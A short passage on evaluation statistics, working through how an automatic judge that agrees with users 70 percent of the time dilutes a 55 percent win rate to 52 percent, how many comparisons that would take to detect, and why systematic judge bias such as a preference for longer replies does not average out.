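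Replacing users with an automatic judge would make each comparison cheaper but require more of them. If the judge agrees with the user 70 percent of the time and its errors are random, a true win rate of 55 percent appears as 0.7 · 0.55 + 0.3 · 0.45 = 52 percent. Distinguishing that from 50 percent would take about 4,900 comparisons. If the errors are systematic, such as a preference for longer replies, more comparisons will not correct them.
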